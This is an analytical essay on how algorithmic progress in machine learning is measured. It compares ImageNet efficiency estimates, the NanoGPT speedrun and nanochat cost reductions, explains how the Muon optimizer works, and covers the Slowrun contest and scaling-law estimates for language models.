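The contest results show what some of it was. In October 2017, Stanford's team trained the ResNet-152 on another type of chip with other software and paid $1,113, less than half as much. Google trained a ResNet-50 on its own cloud chips for $82.07 in March 2018 and for $12.60 that September. Between those two runs, training time fell from 12 hours 27 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the hourly price fell from about $6.60 to $4.60. In March 2020, Alibaba brought the cost down to $7.43 with one machine. With sixteen machines, it finished eight times as fast but paid almost twice as much, because the machines worked less efficiently together.

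Software had plenty of room to improve. In its analysis of the first round, Stanford DAWN found ImageNet entries whose graphics chips ran at about a tenth of their peak speed, while Google's chips reached 45% with ResNet-50, so an engineer could cut the cost severalfold with the same number of FLOPs. But reducing FLOPs doesn't always save time, as Jordan found with the CIFAR-10 programs. The same can be true when running trained networks. *RAM-NAS* (2025) describes two image networks for robots, and the one with fewer FLOPs took longer to process a single image on every device tested.

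### 7.5 million times more effective compute

Hernandez and Brown combined their result with an earlier estimate of how fast training compute was growing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold from 2012, or about tenfold a year. For AlexNet, counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while multiplying the training time by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 33% gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷. Few of the other estimates can be that precise, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

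By 2018 the efficiency gain on ImageNet stood at 25, with ShuffleNet v2. So

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

The product estimates how much more compute than in 2012 someone would have needed to equal the largest systems of 2018 using 2012 methods, with parameters and data scaled up along with the compute. Hernandez and Brown rightly call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. The 25 comes from a small network reaching an easy score on photographs, while the 300,000 comes from a program that learned go by playing against itself. If the gain in go was 5, the product would be 1.5 million, and if it was 500, the product would be 150 million.

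Most of the 7.5-million-fold increase came from compute. If chips doubled in efficiency every two years, they contributed a factor of about 8 over six years, or 13% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms contributed 20%, and the other two-thirds came from spending more money and using more chips at once. That growth couldn't continue at the same rate. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year in recent years.

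Hernandez and Brown expected the factor of 25 to be an underestimate, mainly because it starts from AlexNet and leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. For example, a 2013 method called DQN learned to play simple video games, and they guess that scaling it up to match AlphaGo at Go could have taken at least 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody will run that experiment, so the gain won't appear in any measurement. They suggest that new capabilities might add another factor of 100 or more to algorithmic progress. OpenAI describes a two-stage cycle in which researchers first use a lot of compute to reach a new capability and then reduce the compute it needs.

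The argument is plausible for AlexNet, given the fall in error from 28.2% to 16.4% in two years. But the factor of 100 is an unmeasured judgement, and the argument doesn't show how much of AlexNet's success came from better methods. AlexNet also used far more compute than usual, on graphics cards that few researchers had used before.

### A formula fitted to 124 networks

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tried to avoid choosing a score by fitting one formula to published results from 124 ImageNet networks. They collected each network's accuracy, training compute, number of training images and date, and trained no networks themselves. They left out copies of older networks, which may do better than the originals, and networks from automated design searches.

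Their formula for top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's single best guess is right, is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on logarithmic scales. With the fitted numbers filled in, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

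D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images ÷ 1.28 million).

For AlexNet, the last two terms of each line are zero, so the formula gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%. As compute grows without limit, σ(C) approaches 1, so the formula implies that the methods of 2012 could never exceed 85.6% with ImageNet's own photographs.

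The year terms represent algorithmic progress. Each year adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. So a year of better methods raises C as much as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data. They report an average doubling time of 8.95 months across these fits, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

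The interval is that wide because the dataset is small for a formula with so many unknowns. Very different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and without a penalty on large coefficients, about 5% of the resamplings gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu also had too few early networks to estimate a changing rate of progress, so they assumed a constant one. Their nine-month estimate is therefore not evidence that progress was steady.

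### Dividing the credit

As with the CIFAR-10 features, how much credit the year, the compute and the data each get depends on the order in which one changes them. For a hypothetical 2017 network with 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same photographs, the formula predicts an accuracy of 79.5%, 18.8 points more than it predicts for AlexNet.

| Order of the changes | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute |
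|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first, then compute | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Compute first, then algorithms | 8.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Average | 10.4 points | 8.4 points |

Algorithms get 66% of the credit in one order and 44% in the other. The average, 55%, is the Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With three causes there are six orders, and the rule averages over all of them. It is the only rule with certain reasonable properties, such as dividing up the whole gain and treating equal contributors equally. Authors who use it can't choose the order that suits them, though this doesn't make the resulting split the true one.

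Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 is a later network related to ResNet-50. BiT-L and the two ViT networks are large models from about 2020 onward that were trained on extra images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
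| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the work, attributes roughly 45% of the overall gains to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These shares vary widely over time. Algorithms accounted for most of the gains up to ResNeXt-101, and compute and data accounted for more afterward as developers trained on much larger image datasets. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points hardly changes the shares.

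The paper's table wrongly lists the total improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points. The other rows imply 13.8, since the improvement is 27.6 points from AlexNet to ViT-e and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e. The shares come from the fitted formula, so this error shouldn't affect them.

Erdil and Besiroglu also find that algorithms that save compute explain 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as algorithms that save data. The yearly gain in data efficiency is so uncertain that it could be zero or negative. These results are consistent with Hernandez and Brown's finding that most of EfficientNet's gain came from needing fewer epochs, because Erdil and Besiroglu count each training image once, however often the network sees it. By their measure, going through the same images 4 times instead of 90 saves compute but not data.

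### Nine months or sixteen

A halving time of 16 months lies inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, so the two estimates are compatible. The difference is still large in practice, because halving every nine months for seven years gives about a 650-fold gain rather than a 44-fold one. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the difference, but neither is convincing.

They argue that AlexNet's score is too easy a target, and that it makes better algorithms look less important than a harder one would. To show this, they estimate the halving time at several levels of top-1 accuracy:

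| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The tenfold variation they warn about comes almost entirely from the last row, which is beyond the 85.6% limit that their formula sets for 2012 methods. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time barely changes, which fits Hernandez and Brown's finding of similar halving times, 16 and 17 months, at two different scores. At 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months, so choosing an easy target can't be why Hernandez and Brown got 16.

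The other explanation is software. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that modern reimplementations of old networks benefit from modern libraries and compilers, which would make the old methods look better than they were. But those tools mostly make the same operations run faster, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than training time. The argument is stronger for Erdil and Besiroglu's own data. When a paper didn't give enough detail to count operations, they estimated the number by multiplying training time by the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, which they often assumed was 30%. If utilisation rose over the years, later networks used more FLOPs than this method suggests, and the difference would be counted as algorithmic progress.

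A more likely reason is that the two methods compare different things. Hernandez and Brown tested about fifteen networks at a size and training length that nobody had chosen for the purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu used each network at the scale its designers intended, so their year term deliberately includes the benefit of designs that only work well with a lot of compute. It also includes anything else that improved with time, such as researchers' experience in choosing settings. For the narrower question of how much compute it now takes to repeat an old result, 16 months is the better figure because it comes from actual training runs.

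### The case that compute did most of the work

Thompson and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They searched 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification and translation, and concluded that progress on all of them had relied heavily on more computing power. For ImageNet they had usable figures for 51 networks. Plotting error rate against compute with both on logarithmic scales, they found a slope of −0.11, which means

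compute ∝ error rate⁻⁹.

Halving the error rate would then take about 500 times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which implies a range of 130 to 15,000 times. The three CIFAR-10 speedrun programs gave an exponent of 7.2, near the low end of the interval.

Compute alone explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance among the 51 networks. This variation includes differences among networks from the same year, such as a large research model and a small one for phones, as well as differences between years, so the figure doesn't mean that compute caused 43% of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's 45% comes from comparing a network with a much later one, so its similarity to the 43% is a coincidence.

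Thompson and colleagues also added the year to their regression as a rough measure of algorithmic progress. This explained another 12% of the variation and left the effect of compute unchanged. Three years of algorithmic progress had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to doubling compute every 11 months. This falls between Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months and Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16. The agreement is partly luck, because "compute" in this regression means the operations for a single pass through the network, not all of training, so a network that learns in fewer epochs doesn't count as using less compute.

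Still, the findings about the past are consistent with each other. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and ViT-H/14, about eight years later, used 4 × 10²¹, an increase of almost four powers of ten. Better algorithms over the same period had the same effect as increasing compute by 3.2 powers of ten at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, or 1.8 at Hernandez and Brown's. So compute contributed more than algorithms on either estimate, as Thompson and colleagues say, but algorithms also contributed a great deal.

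They do disagree about what to expect next. Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting ImageNet's error rate from 11.5%, the best in 2020, to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute, and concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming unaffordable. An exponent of 9 gives a factor of only about 1,800. Their figure matches an exponent of about 14, which they estimated from just 13 networks whose papers reported both hardware and training time. Another formula that fitted the data about as well gave a factor of ten trillion. Because these estimates vary so widely, the projection shows little more than that the compute needed rises steeply.

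Thompson and colleagues' estimate also holds algorithms fixed. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 every three years, they would cover a factor of 1,800 in about ten years and 100,000 in fifteen. Thompson and colleagues knew this but doubted that the trend would help. They suggest that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for old scores more than for new ones, or that finding them may itself take more and more compute. Hernandez and Brown believe that progress is faster before anyone reaches a score than after. Nobody has tested either view, because that would require scaling an old method up to a score it may never reach. The shorter halving times at high accuracies are weak evidence for Hernandez and Brown's view, because they depend on a fitted formula with a built-in limit.

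Thompson and colleagues reason that compute for networks of this kind must grow at least as the fourth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take at least 16 times as much compute. The gap between 16 and 500 roughly measures how much algorithms could still improve.

### Vision estimates since 2022

No newer estimate for ImageNet seems to have replaced these. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still cites Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision, which it gives as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI also cites their rate in a forecasting model.

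*GATE* also contains a rough estimate of how far the savings could go. It supposes that a network needs only about 40 parameters for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because photographs vary in roughly 40 independent ways. With 40,000 parameters and 1.28 million images, the rule of six gives

6 × 40,000 × 1.28 million = 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs,

about ten billion times less than ViT-H/14 used. This is hard to believe as a practical target. It allows 240,000 FLOPs per photograph, and an image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. The network would have to learn while doing fewer than two operations on each number it reads. EfficientNet-b0, with 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a much lower accuracy, is still 40,000 times above this floor.

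Most recent work measures language models or general capability instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Hernandez and Brown's approach to check its statistical estimates, by looking for models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less compute. It doesn't have enough starting models of different sizes to tell whether the gain depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested that question with language models and found that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which old algorithm one starts from. Hernandez and Brown had only AlexNet to start from, so we can't tell from their 16-month figure whether a different 2012 network would have given another rate.

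## The race to train GPT-2

Like the ImageNet estimates, the best-known language speedrun measures progress from one old model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants have cut the time to train a small version of it from 45 minutes to less than seven seconds. The yearly rate of progress calculated from this contest can be 1.6-fold or 6.5-fold, depending mainly on whether one starts counting in 2019 or 2024.

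In the NanoGPT speedrun, programs train a model on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, using eight H100s. *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (flukeskywalker) specifies that the target loss of 3.28 is measured on the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's held-out text. The model can use about 124 million parameters per token, as many as the smallest GPT-2 had. Parameters a token doesn't use don't count toward this limit, so a program may keep a much larger table in memory if it looks up only a few rows per token. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and has a harder target loss of 2.92.

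### Catching up with known methods

METR counted 77 records in the main track between May 2024 and March 2026. They came from 36 contributors and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR used an AI coding tool to sort the records by where each idea came from. Ideas imported directly from a paper or software library account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the speedup came from imports.

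Imports accounted for so much of the speedup because the starting program followed GPT-2's recipe closely and lacked improvements that most language models had adopted by 2024. Contestants spent the first eight months adding these, including RoPE, a better way of representing each token's position in the text, and QK-norm, which keeps the numbers used to compare tokens from growing too large. METR found only one invention among the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. That leaves a factor of only about 1.27 for the 19 or so later inventions combined, though they made up about a third of the later records.

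METR also rated how hard each idea would have been to think of, and shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31. One of these ideas, switching to FlexAttention, gave a 30% speedup. FlexAttention was a newly released tool for programming the step in which a transformer compares tokens. Adopting it took little insight, but its developers had done sophisticated work outside the contest, which METR's rating doesn't count.

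*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025, and about seven in ten of them cut the time by less than 2%. For comparison, one unchanged program was 2.7% slower when re-timed with a new timing method and a newer version of its software library. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in labour.

### A lookup table for rare phrases

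In October 2026, Brunborg reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional reduction than all the earlier records since January 2025 had achieved combined.

Web pages contain many quotations, facts and stock phrases that each occur only a few times, and a network learns little from text that appears only once or twice in its training. Brunborg's new program therefore builds a table of n-grams (sequences of n tokens) from 37 billion tokens of training text and records which tokens followed each one. The network receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

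The held-out text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-holding program's loss is 0.03 to 0.19. A loss of 3.4 means giving the right token a probability of about 3%, and a loss of 0.03 means about 97%. But most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

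This record is hard to attribute to any one of the causes a speedrun should separate. The chips and dataset are unchanged, but the program reads nearly four times as many tokens as the 2024 starting program and about 50 times as many as the record-holding programs of late 2025. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more data. Another part comes from using more of the hardware, because the program builds the table on the machine's ordinary processors, which earlier programs left mostly idle.

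FLOP counts don't settle the matter either. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s can do at most 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, even with 8-bit numbers, which double their 16-bit peak speed. The starting program needed 7.4 × 10¹⁸, so the efficiency gain is at least 70-fold by the usual definition. But building the table consists of counting and looking up tokens, which involves hardly any floating-point arithmetic. The definition leaves that work out, so the whole saving counts as an improvement in method.

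### One contest, many yearly rates

The usual way to get a yearly rate is to assume steady growth. For the period METR studied, a factor of 31 in 22 months gives

31^(12/22) = 6.5 times a year.

Other periods give very different answers.

| Period | Time at start and end | Speedup | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 15 | about 60 |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 2.99 to 1.43 minutes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
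| March to October 2026 | 1.43 to 0.11 minutes | 13 | about 80 |
| May 2024 to March 2026 | 45 to 1.43 minutes | 31 | 6.5 |
| May 2024 to October 2026 | 45 to 0.11 minutes | 400 | 12 |

Hans Gundlach, who has estimated the FLOPs behind each record, counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets a gain of 1.61 times a year. The total gain, about 28 times (1.61⁷), is almost the same as METR's, but Gundlach spreads it over seven years instead of 22 months. This assumes that the 2024 starting program was no more efficient than the original GPT-2, apart from its better data, which is reasonable because the program was written as a copy.

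The rate of 6.5 measures how fast contestants could improve an old program when researchers had already published most of the improvements. Using it to forecast the next few years would mean assuming another five-year backlog of improvements. The rate of 1.6 is a better guide to how fast the field produced those improvements, at least for models this small. It is close to the rate of 1.9 after contestants had done most of the catching up, and to the 1.58 that Gundlach and colleagues infer for similar amounts of compute from innovations made between 2012 and 2023.

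The record fell another 13-fold in the seven months after March 2026, although the contest had seemed to be settling down to this long-run rate. Brunborg's program accounts for a factor of 6 and the record before it for 1.7. That earlier record combined a hashed n-gram table of 84.6 million rows with a new optimizer, a shallower network and several other changes, so the list can't show how much each contributed.

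### Fewer FLOPs or faster computing

Gundlach's estimate for the period up to early 2026 implies that everything except the reduction in FLOPs sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. Most of the FLOP savings came from learning more from each token. By late 2025, the record-holding programs in *Modded-NanoGPT* needed one-fourteenth as many tokens as the starting program and ran 15 to 22 times as fast, finishing in two to three minutes.

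The factor of 1.1 still looks low, given how much engineering contestants did. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the seconds saved by 16 changes in 2025. It classes ten as machine learning, which saved about 19 seconds in total, and six as engineering, which saved 9. In Brunborg's list, some records from January 2025 to March 2026 seem to consist only of faster code, new library versions and quicker communication between chips. Their speedups multiply to roughly 1.25.

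Both figures could be right if other changes lowered utilisation at the same time. For example, smaller networks and batches give each chip less work to do at once, and engineers may have spent much of their effort making up for this. But the FLOP counts are estimates, and a 15% error in them would also explain the difference.

Parker Whitfill also starts from the original GPT-2 but arrives at a much larger total. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach agree that FLOP efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, but Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell 707-fold. Over seven years, those rates compound to a factor of 27 to 41, so the remaining factor of 17 to 26 must come from faster computing on the same hardware.

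Whitfill's total includes the switch to 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention, a way of comparing tokens that moves less data to and from the chip's memory. The number format alone raises an A100's peak speed by a factor of 16, which could account for most of the remaining factor. The speedrun's gains include little of this improvement because its starting program already used both techniques. OpenAI's 2019 training run probably gained less from the format change than Whitfill's comparison suggests, because it used Google's TPU chips, which already multiplied in a 16-bit format.

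METR contrasts Whitfill's total of 707 with a total of about 75 from Gundlach, but Gundlach's figure is for cost. It probably comes from the fall in the price of training the largest GPT-2, which Gundlach puts at up to $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in 2024. If so, it includes the effect of cheaper hardware, which Whitfill's total leaves out.

### From $43,000 to $73

A contest with a fixed dataset can't show how much better data have helped. Karpathy's nanochat project allows any training data and aims to match the largest GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The target is GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure of 22 benchmarks. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, reports reaching it in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The estimate for 2019 is

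32 × 168 hours × $8 = $43,000,

so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't give their shares.

The hardware share can be calculated from prices and peak speeds. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 "chips", but Google's price of $8 an hour was for a device with four chips and a combined peak of 420 trillion FLOP per second. A dollar therefore bought at most 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At Karpathy's price of $24 an hour for eight H100s, a dollar now buys up to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic, 6.3 times as many.

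Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2, which cost $672 and also used H100s, is an intermediate result that helps divide the rest of the reduction. It used fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original probably used about 100 billion, counting repeats. According to Gundlach, this cut FLOPs roughly threefold. Assuming an H100 cost $3.44 an hour in 2024, the full reduction divides as follows.

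| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| More peak FLOPs per dollar, 2019 to 2026 | 6.3 |
| Fewer training tokens, 2019 to 2024 | 3 |
| Everything else, 2019 to 2024 | 3.9 |
| Methods and software, 2024 to 2026 | 8 |
| Product | about 590 |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 29% of the reduction, and methods and software since 2024 account for 33%.

The 3.9 is the factor that the other rows leave unexplained. By the rule of six, utilisation would have risen from about 11% in 2019 to 43% in 2024, which is believable. Gundlach got a smaller remainder, 2.25, mainly by using 1,979 trillion FLOP per second as the H100's peak speed. NVIDIA gives that rate for 8-bit numbers, or for 16-bit numbers when half the parameters are zero. Using the ordinary 16-bit rate, which is half as high, halves the hardware factor and doubles the remainder. Gundlach also warns that the 2019 prices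 and token counts could be wrong by a factor of four, so the middle two rows are very rough.

The figure of 8 is more reliable, because both runs used the same kind of chip and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. But the runs had different targets. The 2024 run matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a single benchmark in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short passage.

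Better data seem to have saved more for the smallest GPT-2. Karpathy's copy of that model matched the original's HellaSwag score after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI had used. Including this factor of 10 would raise Gundlach's total gain from about 30-fold to 300-fold, and the yearly gain from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold. But OpenAI had probably trained on a smaller dataset, repeated about ten times, and Gundlach suspects that better text in the same quantity would have saved a factor of only 2 to 4. FineWeb-Edu may also just resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's training text did.

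By March 2026 nanochat took only two hours and cost $48. Blockchain News attributes part of this improvement to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia that speedrun contestants couldn't have used. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* credits Muon and an improvement to it called Polar Express for the drop from $43,000 to $48, without mentioning cheaper hardware or better data.

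### How Muon works

Muon is still the speedrun's best-known invention. Keller Jordan and others developed it during the contest as an alternative to Adam, which had been the standard optimizer for about a decade. Most of a transformer's parameters form matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. Adam adjusts each number in a matrix separately, while Muon adjusts the matrix as a whole.

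Suppose a layer's gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Adam divides each number by its own recent size, so its first step changes all four parameters by the same amount. That step alters the layer's output when its two inputs rise together, but has no effect when one input rises as much as the other falls. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it affects both cases equally. This lets the network also learn from weak patterns in the gradient, which stronger ones would otherwise dominate.

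In general, any matrix G can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V only rotate or reflect and S stretches by a different amount in each direction. In the example, the amounts are 1.9 and 0.1. Muon first averages the gradient over recent steps, then replaces the result with U Vᵀ, which has the same directions but stretches every one of them by 1.

Computing U and V exactly is slow on AI chips, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ using matrix multiplication, which the chips do fast. A simple version uses the polynomial p(s) = 1.5s − 0.5s³. Applying it repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. The matrix formula 1.5G − 0.5GGᵀG applies p to every stretch in G at once, without having to find them. G must first be scaled down so that no stretch is larger than 1.

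Very small stretches would need many repetitions of this formula. Muon therefore uses a polynomial that rises more steeply from zero, 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, and applies it five times. This raises a stretch of 0.01 to about 0.70, which is close enough to 1 for training. Polar Express instead calculates the best coefficients for each repetition. This is more accurate, but in Brunborg's list it cut the record only from 149 seconds to 148.6.

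### Muon in larger models

Muon is also used outside the speedrun. METR mentions two large Chinese models trained with it, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, and the Simons Foundation reports that DeepSeek released another in 2026. Adoption alone doesn't show how much compute Muon saved.

Wen, Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the saving in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam. Wen and colleagues suspected many of those comparisons were unfair, because settings that suit one optimizer may not suit another and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully. They tuned ten optimizers separately, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and with several amounts of training data. The fastest, including Muon, all worked with whole matrices. They were about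 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

The gain of 1.26 in the speedrun, at 0.12 billion parameters, is consistent with this. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and adding RoPE. If someone had compared a carefully tuned Muon with the original program, Muon might have received credit for part of that saving too.

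METR uses Muon as an example of an innovation whose benefits grow with scale, but Wen and colleagues found that its benefits shrink with scale, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters. If they kept shrinking, Muon would be nearly useless for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Its developers still chose Muon, which suggests that the benefits stop shrinking or that Muon has other advantages in large runs. But without a well-tuned comparison at that size, it would be unwise to assume that Muon saves a frontier developer even 10%.

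The speedrun's other methods have had mixed success in larger models. Gundlach finds that the total speedup is similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the small model. Most of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, but Karpathy reports that some speedrun methods didn't work in nanochat and that settings tuned on small models didn't always suit larger ones.

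### Optimizers on many tasks

A record for one network on one dataset can't show whether an optimizer is good in general. The speedrun's optimizer-only track still has only one task, and it counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect reports that AI agents reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. An optimizer could need the fewest steps and still be slower in practice if each step took longer.

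AlgoPerf avoids both problems by timing optimizers on fixed hardware across many tasks, including speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, the 2025 analysis of its first competition, covers 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, which also works with whole matrices, won the category that allowed tuning for each task and was about 28% faster than a baseline based on Adam. A version of AdamW that needs no schedule for shrinking its steps won the category for methods that must work without tuning.

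This is better evidence for matrix-based optimizers than a speedrun record, because entrants couldn't fit their method to a single network. The gain is also close to Muon's 1.26 in the speedrun. Saving around a quarter of the time on small and medium-sized networks is valuable, but it explains only a small part of a 31-fold speedup.

### Fixing the data instead of the time

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reverses the speedrun's constraint by limiting entrants to 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a hundredth of what the speedrun's starting program used. Entrants can train on the text as many times as they like, and the lowest loss wins. Three tracks limit the time on eight H100s, and a fourth allows almost unlimited compute.

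| Track | First loss | Record by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.428 | 3.332 |
| One hour | 3.402 | 3.195 |
| Two hours | 3.203 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | 3.402 | 3.001 |

The organisers argue that a race against the clock excludes methods that learn more from the same text but need more computation. They accept that speedruns have also improved data efficiency, since using less text is one way to finish sooner. But a method that needs half as much text and three times as much computation would make a speedrun slower.

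Such methods do very well in the Slowrun. Its first program trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the speedrun lets a model use for each token. A model that large can easily memorise 100 million tokens, and at first the larger model did worse than one with 1.4 billion parameters. The organisers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to discourage memorising. In research they cite, the best weight decay for scarce data was up to 30 times the usual amount.

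Later entrants to the one-hour track ran some of the network's layers several times for each token, whereas speedrunners removed layers to save time. In the unlimited track, entrants trained many models and combined their predictions. That track's record took 68 hours on 32 H100s, about 350 times the compute of the first program.

The two contests can rank the same program in opposite ways. In March 2026, an entry in the Slowrun's one-hour track reached a loss of 3.278 after 55.7 minutes. This is roughly the speedrun's target, though the contests may not use exactly the same held-out text or split it into tokens in the same way. The entry took longer than the speedrun's starting program, which copied a 2019 recipe, on the same hardware, but it used a hundredth as much text. Brunborg's program is about 500 times as fast as the Slowrun entry but uses 370 times as much text.

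Which of them is better therefore depends on what a developer is short of. The speedrun rewards methods that suit someone with plenty of text but limited chip time, while the Slowrun rewards those that suit someone who has already used all the good text available. A few methods have helped under both constraints, including extra connections between distant layers, training the network to predict several tokens ahead, and the Muon optimizer. In the Slowrun organisers' tests with 100 million tokens, Muon beat AdamW and two other optimizers.

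## Language models from 2012 to 2023

A speedrun covers one small model on one dataset. To estimate progress across the whole field, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to published results, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for ImageNet. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Nobody has observed a gain of that size directly. Another team rebuilt the main inventions of the period and tested them on small models, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

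### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 models on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Their formula uses each model's loss on the test text, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. All four were available for 231 models, about 60% of the total.

Their starting point was a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training data:

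L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no one can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%.

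Ho and colleagues made both terms shrink with time as well:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt),

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model published one year later then behaves as if it had e^(a/α) times as many parameters and e^(b/β) times as much text. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two factors multiply, and effective compute doubles every

ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β) years.

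The best estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Their preferred version leaves out E, which the data were too noisy to estimate reliably. Versions in which the exponents change over time predicted almost as well, so these data can't show whether better methods shift the whole curve or make it steeper.

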